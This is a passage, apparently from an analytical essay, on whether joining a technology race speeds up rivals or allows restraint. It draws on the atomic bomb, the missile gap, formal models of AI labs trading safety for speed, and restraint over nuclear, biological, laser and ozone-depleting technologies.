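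The cancellation also did not leave the field to private companies. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder, committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate. The research includes a few small outdoor experiments, which must meet conditions on public consultation and openness.

If SCoPEx had been completed rather than cancelled, governments would have had an example of an open outdoor experiment under independent review, and they could have held Stardust to the same standard. This benefit is plausible, but nobody can measure it, and the example might just as easily have made outdoor tests of every kind seem more acceptable.

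### When a builder has room to choose

Builders have the most room to choose early on, before a design is locked in, but that is also when a technology's effects are hardest to predict. This is Collingridge's dilemma, and it gives builders a reason to keep several options open.

Builders also need money or protection that lets them bear the cost of an unusual choice. Aircraft companies could struggle with APT for years because the air force covered their costs and paid them a profit. A start-up that has to raise money every year has much less freedom, even if its founders are more careful than anyone else in the field.

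Builders also have more freedom when buyers can't easily compare products. Noble observed that firms rarely checked whether an expensive machine had paid for itself, so managers could keep their preferences without evidence for them. Patients choosing a fertility clinic can look up its success rate but can't easily judge how careful its laboratory is. A clinic can therefore be more or less careful than others without its patients noticing.

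These conditions make it matter more who builds the technology, but they don't make any particular builder better. In most of these cases, whoever paid for the technology or licensed it had the most influence. The air force and the navy chose designs as customers, and Parliament changed IVF without running a laboratory. An engineer or small company that joins a project to improve it will usually have far less power than these institutions did, and should ask who controls the budget and the specification before assuming that joining will change the result.

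## Does joining speed up the race?

An engineer or company with little influence over a technology's design may still affect how fast other people build it. The argument for joining assumes that this effect is small. In the simple model the effect is *a*, and the worked example used a tenth of a unit for illustration. The atomic bomb is the best-known case of people joining a race to beat a worse rival, and the effect was probably much larger there.

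### The race against a German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, names four émigré scientists of Jewish descent who feared a Nazi bomb: Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein in America, and Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch in Britain. In 1939 Szilard drafted a warning letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls worked out that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium rather than tons. A British committee confirmed in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and Roosevelt approved further work that October.

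Germany never mounted an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had concluded by late 1942 that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail, and they continued only with research. The historian David Holloway, in the same museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), cites an estimate of about 1,000 people in the whole German project. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000. When the armaments minister Albert Speer asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what he needed, Heisenberg requested so little money that Speer concluded the scientists weren't serious. Historians still disagree about whether Heisenberg misunderstood the physics, lacked enthusiasm or hid what he knew.

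The Allies knew little of this because their intelligence was fragmentary. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a mission called Alsos to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 it found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the project to deter Hitler, asked to leave once this became clear. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that Groves had already said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. Some wanted to see whether the calculations were right, some hoped to save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought the majority had no moral scruples about the work. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, and the project tested a bomb less than seven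 months later.

### The Soviet response to Hiroshima

Soviet physicists worked out on their own that a bomb might be possible. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that 10 kilograms of fissile material would be enough, but the German invasion stopped their work. A spy's copy of the British committee's report reached Moscow that October. Nobody acted on it, partly because the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942. Its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, later complained to Beria that despite progress in 1943–44 the situation remained "completely unsatisfactory". Holloway calculated that the Soviet project in early 1945 was no bigger than the German one.

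On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb his government's highest priority. "Ask for whatever you like," he told Kurchatov, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved in the Soviet project, about half of them in mining or prospecting for uranium. The Soviets also got technical help from the Manhattan Project through Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who was spying for them. He described the plutonium bomb in detail, and they copied its design for their first bomb, which they tested in August 1949.

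### If the United States had not built first

If the United States had refused to build an atomic bomb, Hitler would almost certainly still not have had one. The Germans had scaled back their plans by the end of 1942 for their own reasons, and they seem to have known little about the American project. When captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima on the BBC, Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic. Britain had decided in 1941 to build one and would probably have carried on, though more slowly.

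The Soviet case is much harder to judge. Carnegie Quarterly reports that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates that spies saved them about two years. But these estimates are for a world without the spies, where Hiroshima and the Soviet crash programme that followed it still happened. Holloway also thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if President Truman had told him openly about the American one, but this too assumes that an American bomb existed.

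Without an American bomb, Stalin would have had no demonstration that the weapon worked, no American monopoly to break, and a ruined country to rebuild. But he had excellent physicists, expected another great war within twenty or thirty years, and was spending heavily on rockets, radar and jet engines. The Soviet Union could plausibly have built a bomb sometime in the 1950s, or kept its project small for much longer. American participation therefore brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least two years and possibly by ten or more.

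The original decision was still defensible, because in 1942 nobody in Washington knew how far along the German project was, and even a small chance of a Nazi bomb was a strong reason to build one first. That reason was gone by the end of 1944, but the Manhattan Project continued.

### The missile gap

American leaders overestimated a rival again in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, politicians and air force officers warned of a "missile gap". In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and some air force estimates were higher. Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake by boasting. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still more than the true number of about four.

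John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a missile gap that he said favoured the Soviet Union. As president he learned that the gap favoured the United States, but his government still expanded the missile force, which eventually included 1,000 new Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built quickly and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by 1970. It might have built many of them anyway, so the American expansion may explain only part of that growth.

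Someone who joins a race out of fear is relying on an estimate of the rival's progress, and in both of these cases the estimate was badly wrong for years. Governments can also underestimate their rivals. The Soviet test of 1949 came sooner than most Americans expected.

### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

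A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Under each of three assumptions about what the teams know, Armstrong and colleagues calculated the equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its own safety level. In the table, *n* is the number of teams, *x* is the winner's capability and Δ is its lead over the second team.

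| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk of disaster when *μ* is small |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *μ* / (*en*) | 1 − *μ* / (*en*) |
| Only its own | *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *μn* / [(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] |
| Everyone's | Δ / *e* | 1 − *μ* / [*e*(*n* + 1)] |

These risk formulas hold while *μ* is below a threshold that depends on what teams know about capabilities. If they know none, the threshold is *en*, and the risk above it is zero. If they know only their own, the threshold is *en* − *e* + 1, and the risk above it is (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ / [(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ]. If they know everyone's, the threshold is *e*, and the risk above it is the formula in the table plus (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / [*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ].

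If two fully hostile teams (*e* = 1) have *μ* = 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, a team that cuts its safety level, *s*, by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* to it, so it gains 0.01 × *s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a 0.01 risk of disaster, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss until *s* falls to 0.5. Both teams therefore cut safety to 0.5, which leaves them with equal chances of winning, as before, and a 50 per cent risk of disaster.

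The formulas give these risks for other cases with *μ* = 1:

| Teams | Hostility | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

Less hostility always lowers the risk. Knowledge of capabilities raises it, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. More teams usually raise the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

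A team with no rivals would take full precautions because it has nobody to outpace. The second team therefore adds the most risk, raising it from zero to at least 50 per cent if the teams are fully hostile. An eleventh team raises it only from 90 to 91 per cent when capabilities are unknown. This supports the claim that one more participant in a crowded field makes little difference, but it counts strongly against starting a race.

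All the teams in the model are alike, so it can't show what happens when an unusually careful one joins. They also choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other.

### What newer models change

Models from 2026 that let firms respond to each other reach a different conclusion about information. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that each decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, and both trust each other to be rational, they stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If detection is too slow, both may continue until disaster. Faster detection doesn't always help, though. When trust is moderate, it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. The firms in this model learn that a rival has stopped, whereas the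 dangerous knowledge in the 2013 model was that a rival was close behind.

In most of the newer models, more competitors mean more danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that when the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. With enough firms, they race even though they expect building the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it stayed out of the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

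In the same model, a firm that can credibly commit to caution leads its rivals to slow down too, which would make the replacement rate negative. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about what a single firm can achieve. In his main example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A common rule on research spending would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 per cent. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario, so his results illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts.

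There is some evidence that people behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A careful entrant that overtakes a rival may therefore make that rival less careful.

### How an entrant speeds up its rivals

The bomb and recent AI models show several ways in which one participant's work can speed up another's:

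- It proves that the thing is possible. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. But as Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, point out, the release showed rivals that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.
- It publishes its methods. Zeldovich and Khariton based their 1941 calculation on a paper by Peierls, who had wondered whether to publish it. OpenAI built on the transformer design that Google published in 2017.
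- It trains people who then take their knowledge elsewhere. The Soviet Union took about 200 people from Germany to work on uranium enrichment and other parts of its project, and AI companies hire each other's researchers.
- It attracts investment. Kurchatov had pleaded for resources for years, and Hiroshima got them for him.
- It frightens rivals into hurrying. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, which undermines the case for racing in the first place.

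Secrecy keeps methods from being published, but it does much less to reduce rivals' fear, and it can even reveal that a project exists. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and, according to Scientific Russia, urged Stalin to start a Soviet bomb project.

An entrant can also slow its rivals by taking scarce materials. Groves tried this with uranium and claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium supplies. The Soviets then found large deposits in East Germany. Arbel and Tokson note that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because rivals can't easily copy the factories and practical skills required. An entrant speeds others up most when they mainly lack knowledge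 or motivation.

### Can a careful leader slow down?

People who favour joining reply that a careful team can get ahead and then use its lead to slow down. The 2013 model partly supports them. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the hostility between teams, so a longer lead allows more safety. But when *μ* = 1, the average lead falls from a third with two teams to a quarter with three. A careful newcomer that fails to take the lead may leave the existing leader with less time for precautions.

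The lead also has to last longer than the safety work. Suppose a company is twelve months ahead and needs nine months for testing. If rivals copy enough of its work to gain four months, its lead shrinks to eight months, which is too short to finish testing before they catch up. The company also has to know how far ahead it is, and the Allies did not know this in 1943.

It also matters when a leading laboratory slows down. In Gan's example, a laboratory that spends 25 per cent of its computing power on research from the start, instead of 50 per cent, arrives only about four months later, because computing power keeps growing. At full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. On those assumptions, a leader should save most of its lead for slowing down near the end.

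Slowing down must also be in the leader's interest. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study a leader that can pause while safety research and its rival catch up. It pauses if the danger is great enough and safety research isn't too far behind, and otherwise keeps racing. Its choice depends heavily on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. In one of their examples, both firms would be better off pacing themselves. But against a rival that never slows down, the leader races because it earns 0.345 that way and 0.340 by slowing down for a while, a difference of under 2 per cent.

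Finally, the followers have to use what the leader learns, or somebody has to stop them from finishing the technology without it. Otherwise the leader's caution makes only its own version safer, and a follower later builds one carelessly.

By the end of 1944 the United States had no German rival in building an atomic bomb and was more than four years ahead of the Soviet Union, but its leaders did not slow down. They were at war with Japan and hoped the bomb would end the war. A company with a long lead wouldn't face that pressure, though its investors might also press it to finish quickly.

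## Restraint among rival states: nuclear, biological and laser weapons

Once the United States and then the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, it was too late to prevent the weapon, but governments could still try to limit how many countries built it. They later tried to ban all biological weapons and one use of lasers. Restraint should be hardest to maintain with weapons like these, because a state that holds back may lose a war to one that doesn't. How well it worked depends on whether development stopped and stayed stopped, whether restraint was the reason, and whether it prevented any harm.

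### Kennedy's forecast and the nine nuclear states

On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. According to the American Presidency Project's transcript, Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that the four nuclear powers might become ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face a world in which as many as 25 nations had nuclear weapons.

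Sixty-three years later, nine states have nuclear weapons. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists them as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

Restraint doesn't explain the whole difference between the nine states that have nuclear weapons and the 25 Kennedy described. He was arguing for a treaty and describing what might happen without one. A state's ability to build a bomb is also a poor guide to whether it wants one. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that dozens of states now have the money and skill to build nuclear weapons, yet few have done so. Countries that started work on a bomb and then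 stopped are better evidence of restraint.

### The states that gave up nuclear programmes

Maas, in his Verfassungsblog essay, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and reports that they abandoned most of them. Some never got beyond studies, while South Africa finished six bombs. The best-known cases are these:

| Country | How far it got | How the programme ended |
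|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Research and design work from 1945 | Cost, military doubts and domestic opposition; signed the non-proliferation treaty in 1968 |
| Switzerland | Studies and planning | Joined the treaty in 1977 and closed its last planning committee in 1988 |
| South Korea | Secret programme in the 1970s | American pressure |
| Taiwan | Secret work in the 1970s and 1980s | American pressure; closed its main research reactor in 1988 |
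| Argentina and Brazil | Enrichment plants that no inspectors visited | Civilian governments agreed to inspect each other in 1991 |
| South Africa | Six finished bombs | Dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991 |
| Iraq | Large secret programme | Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, then inspections |
| Libya | Bought equipment and a weapon design | Deal with the United States and Britain in 2003 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Inherited Soviet warheads | Sent them to Russia by 1996 |

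Development stopped in all of these countries, and none is known to have restarted it. The reasons vary widely. Iraq stopped because it lost a war. South Africa gave up its bombs as Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Cold War was ending, so it had less to fear. Its white government may also have wanted to keep the weapons from its successors. Ukraine had the warheads on its territory, but Moscow controlled the codes needed to launch them.

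Later events have made restraint look dangerous in some of these cases. Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine assurances about its borders in 1994, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, fell in 2011 after a NATO bombing campaign. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons.

### How guarantees, inspections, supplier controls and pressure worked together

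The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members, according to the United Nations (2026). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967, could keep them but had to pursue disarmament. Every other member promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These members refused nuclear weapons collectively, many of them conditionally.

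South Korea shows how the treaty combined with other measures. Its government started a weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of troops and made the American promise of protection look less reliable. It needed a plant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and France agreed to sell one. American officials pressed France to drop the sale and warned South Korea that it was putting the alliance at risk. South Korea joined the treaty in 1975 and gave up the purchase the next year. The United States could threaten to weaken the alliance, and it could block the work because few countries supplied the technology. A country that had its own uranium plants and didn't rely on American protection would have been much harder to stop.

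After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on stricter common conditions for sales. These controls slow a weapons programme and force the buyer into illegal markets, where it is more likely to attract attention.

The treaty has no enforcement of its own, so inspections mainly help other governments decide when to use sanctions or threats. Inspections failed badly in Iraq. According to CSIS, Iraq belonged to the treaty while it ran the secret programme that came to light in 1991, and experts later concluded that it might have been less than a year from a test. Until then, inspectors had mostly checked that the sites a country declared were not producing weapons. The agency now also tries to establish that a country has no undeclared sites,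 and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more access. Even so, it largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

No country has built a nuclear weapon while remaining a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under inspection. This is partly because a government that wants to build one has a strong reason to leave first, as North Korea did three years before its first test in 2006. But leaving gives other states a warning they can act on.

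Force has a mixed record of stopping nuclear weapons programmes. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Iraq's leaders responded by starting a more determined programme in secret. If she is right, the attack sped up Iraq's search for a bomb.

Among non-nuclear states, one country's decision not to build the bomb probably made others less likely to build it. Sweden's decision gave no other country a reason to build one in its place, and Argentina and Brazil each lost their main reason to build a bomb when the other stopped. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty did little at first to restrain the countries that already had nuclear weapons. The world's stock of warheads grew from roughly 38,000 in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. The two superpowers continued their arms race while cooperating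 to stop other countries from getting the bomb. CSIS traces that cooperation to their surprise at China's first nuclear test in 1964.

### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

Sceptics reply that most members never wanted nuclear weapons, so joining was only a sign of restraint they already had. Ireland, for example, proposed an early version of the treaty and has never tried to build a bomb, so its membership prevented nothing. If countries like Ireland join and countries that want a bomb stay out, members will build fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty has no effect.

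Statistical studies long disagreed about this. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 found less proliferation among members, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with the sceptics' objection directly in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Their method had three main steps:

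1. They treated each country in each year as a separate case, and used its characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have joined the treaty.
2. They matched cases in which a country was a member with very similar cases in which a country was not. This removed many of the comparisons between countries like Ireland and countries with serious enemies.
3. They compared how often the countries in the two matched groups pursued nuclear weapons, using a regression to adjust for remaining differences.

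They estimated that a state outside the treaty had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. They also found that members were less likely to succeed in acquiring a weapon.

Matching can only account for what researchers can observe, and governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons. If governments that secretly wanted a bomb tended to stay out, the estimate exaggerates the treaty's effect. But some, such as Iraq and Libya, joined and then cheated, which makes the treaty look less effective than it would if only sincere governments had joined. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that anyone can settle the question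 this way, because governments chose whether to join.

The histories of individual countries also support a middle view. The treaty probably made little difference to Sweden, which was already losing interest in nuclear weapons. It mattered more in South Korea and Taiwan, where membership and inspections reinforced American pressure, though that pressure might have worked without the treaty.

Keeping the number of nuclear states down very probably reduced the danger, because every additional one adds another set of leaders, warning systems and guards that can fail, and a single failure could kill millions of people. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons could make war less likely, because nuclear states have to be careful with one another. Both Waltz's supporters and his critics could cite the fighting in May 2025 between India and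 Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. SIPRI notes that India struck bases that probably had nuclear roles, though both countries took steps to avoid escalation.

### The treaty in 2026

The restraint is now less secure. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on criticism of Iran in the text. Iran rejected the criticism and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had expired in February.

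Iran is the most urgent case. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports further strikes in a war that began on 28 February 2026. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran has declared but not let anyone inspect. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites either. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly demanded access on 19 November.

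Iran was still a member of the treaty in late November. But Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reports that the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided to leave. The bombing has reduced what Iran can produce, but it has also left other governments knowing less about what Iran is doing and strengthened the argument of Iranians who want a bomb.

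American guarantees are also less convincing than they were. SIPRI reports that Germany and several other European countries want French and British nuclear protection to supplement America's. None of them has started a weapons programme, but if they came to doubt all such protection, several could build a bomb much faster than South Korea could have in the 1970s.

### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

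On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. Joy admired this decision, which was unilateral, although Nixon also backed a British proposal for a treaty. The worry about copying that Joy described was one reason for it. Nixon's advisers also thought the weapons too unpredictable to be of much use to a country that already had nuclear ones, and the programme was unpopular at home. The United States stopped developing the weapons and had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

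The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspections on its territory, and Western governments accepted a treaty without inspections, partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

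The Soviet Union signed the convention and greatly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business but did secret weapons work alongside the military's laboratories. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued, and ordered it to end.

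The dates fit the claim that refusal only hands the work to someone worse. The United States stopped, and within about five years the more secretive Soviet government was doing far more. Simply comparing the two programmes would give a replacement rate well above 1, but the Soviet expansion may have had other causes. There are three possible accounts of how the two decisions were connected.

Many Soviet leaders apparently didn't believe that the United States had really abandoned its biological weapons programme. This counts against the view that they expanded their own programme because the American withdrawal gave them a chance to get ahead. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the United States was still running a secret programme. American intelligence may have encouraged this mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former American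 diplomat, has described an operation that used double agents to persuade the Soviet Union that American biological weapons work was continuing.

The second account is that the American decision made no difference. The Soviet programme began in the 1920s, decades before the American withdrawal, and its expansion had supporters at home. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind under Stalin, who backed the crank biologist Trofim Lysenko. In the early 1970s the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov and others told the leadership that the new molecular biology had military uses. Weapons money was a way to rebuild their field. The programme could have expanded for these reasons even if Nixon had kept the American one.

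The third account combines parts of the other two and holds that the American refusal might have led the Soviet Union to stop, but didn't. Nixon's decision gave Soviet leaders a real opportunity to end the competition, but they didn't take it, and without inspections neither government could reassure the other. This account seems the most likely, though Soviet records are too incomplete to rule out some opportunism. The refusal was probably not a significant cause of the Soviet programme, and it was certainly not enough to prevent it.

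It's also unlikely that continuing its programme would have made the United States safer. The work might have given Soviet spies more results to steal, as Fuchs did at Los Alamos, and it would have confirmed Soviet suspicions. It would not have protected anyone from the Soviet weapons, which the United States could already deter with nuclear ones.

The effect on other countries is harder to assess. *Our WMD treaties are working*, a review of the main weapons agreements, concludes that they have curbed the spread and use of such weapons, though some agreements have done more than others. Iraq and South Africa nevertheless ran secret biological weapons programmes in the 1980s, and in the 1990s American officials suspected about a dozen countries of having them. No state has used biological weapons on a large scale in war since Japan did so in China before and during the Second World War. But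 that includes the years from 1945 to 1972, before the convention existed, so the convention can't be the only reason.

The Biological Weapons Convention did change what governments were willing to admit. Hardly any government now claims a right to have biological weapons, and a programme that must stay hidden can't openly recruit staff, train soldiers or threaten an enemy. Secrecy therefore makes cheating harder, though the Soviet Union managed it for nearly twenty years. Negotiators tried to add inspections in the 1990s. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. American officials still accuse Russia of running an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

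### The ban on blinding lasers

By the early 1990s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and several were developing portable lasers that could damage people's eyes. A laser strong enough to disable a gunsight can also blind the soldier looking through it. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross pushed for a ban, and Human Rights Watch drew attention to about ten American laser programmes. In 1995 the Chinese state company Norinco was offering a laser weapon, the ZM-87, at arms fairs and advertising eye injuries as one of its uses.

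The American government at first opposed a ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. In September 1995 the Pentagon adopted a policy against them. The next month it cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that the army was about to put into production, and governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol banning blinding lasers. The protocol took effect in 1998 and now has more than 100 members, including the United States, Russia and China.

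The ban covers only the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It does not forbid countries to develop, make or keep them. Range-finders and bomb-guiding lasers remain legal, as do "dazzlers", which temporarily overwhelm a person's sight. If one of these blinds somebody by accident, the user has not broken the protocol, although armies must take precautions to avoid blinding people.

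Within those limits, compliance has been very good. There is no confirmed case since 1995 of an army using a laser designed to blind people permanently. China reportedly built only a couple of dozen ZM-87s and had stopped production by about 2000. Work on other military lasers continued. American troops used dazzlers at checkpoints in Iraq and accidentally injured some of their own soldiers' eyes. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a laser. Several countries now have lasers powerful enough to burn through drones, and these could also injure people's eyes.

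By accepting the ban, rich countries gave up a minor weapon and protected their own forces from it, while keeping the lasers they cared about most. The cancelled American rifle and the Chinese sales brochure suggest some demand for the weapon, but armies already have rifles, artillery and bombs to stop enemy soldiers, and smoke and protective goggles can weaken a laser. The weapons would also have been small and fairly cheap, so poorer armies and armed groups could soon have bought them. Rich countries rely heavily on pilots and on soldiers who look through magnifying sights, who would have been especially vulnerable.

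The protocol may not have caused all of the restraint, since blinding lasers were of little value to armies, which might have lost interest anyway. But the timing suggests that it had some effect, because the Americans cancelled a weapon that was ready for production just as the negotiations were ending. The ban also came before any army depended on blinding lasers, so there were few soldiers, factories or suppliers to resist it. It probably spared some people permanent blindness, though the number is unknown because it depends on how widely armies would have used the weapons.

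### A missile that the United States abandoned and Russia revived

In all three fields somebody had a working weapon before the restraint began, so restraint could only limit who held the weapon or how they used it. Governments have stopped earlier in other cases, but those are harder to interpret. Maas writes in Verfassungsblog that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", radioactive material meant to poison an area. They gave up little, because they already had nuclear weapons, which did more damage and whose use was easier to plan.

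Another of his examples is the nuclear-powered cruise missile. The United States tested engines for one in the early 1960s and cancelled the project in 1964, before a missile had flown. The design was provocative and would have spread radioactive material along its path, and ordinary ballistic missiles could do the same job sooner and more reliably. For decades this looked like prevention, but Russia has since developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik. SIPRI reports that after several failures Russia claimed a successful flight of more than 14,000 kilometres in 2025. Russian leaders say they want weapons that can get past American missile defences, a reason that was much weaker in 1964. The American cancellation didn't cause the Russian project, which came some forty or more years later, but no treaty or inspection stood in Russia's way when its reasons changed.

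## Restraint in civilian technology: CFCs, cloning, gene editing and supersonic flight

Civilian technology should be easier to restrain than weapons, because no country's survival depends on it. But companies in many countries may be able to make the same product, so a ban in one country can send buyers to another.

### Closing the market for CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic gases that don't burn. Manufacturers once used them in fridges, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries took similar steps.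 In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol.

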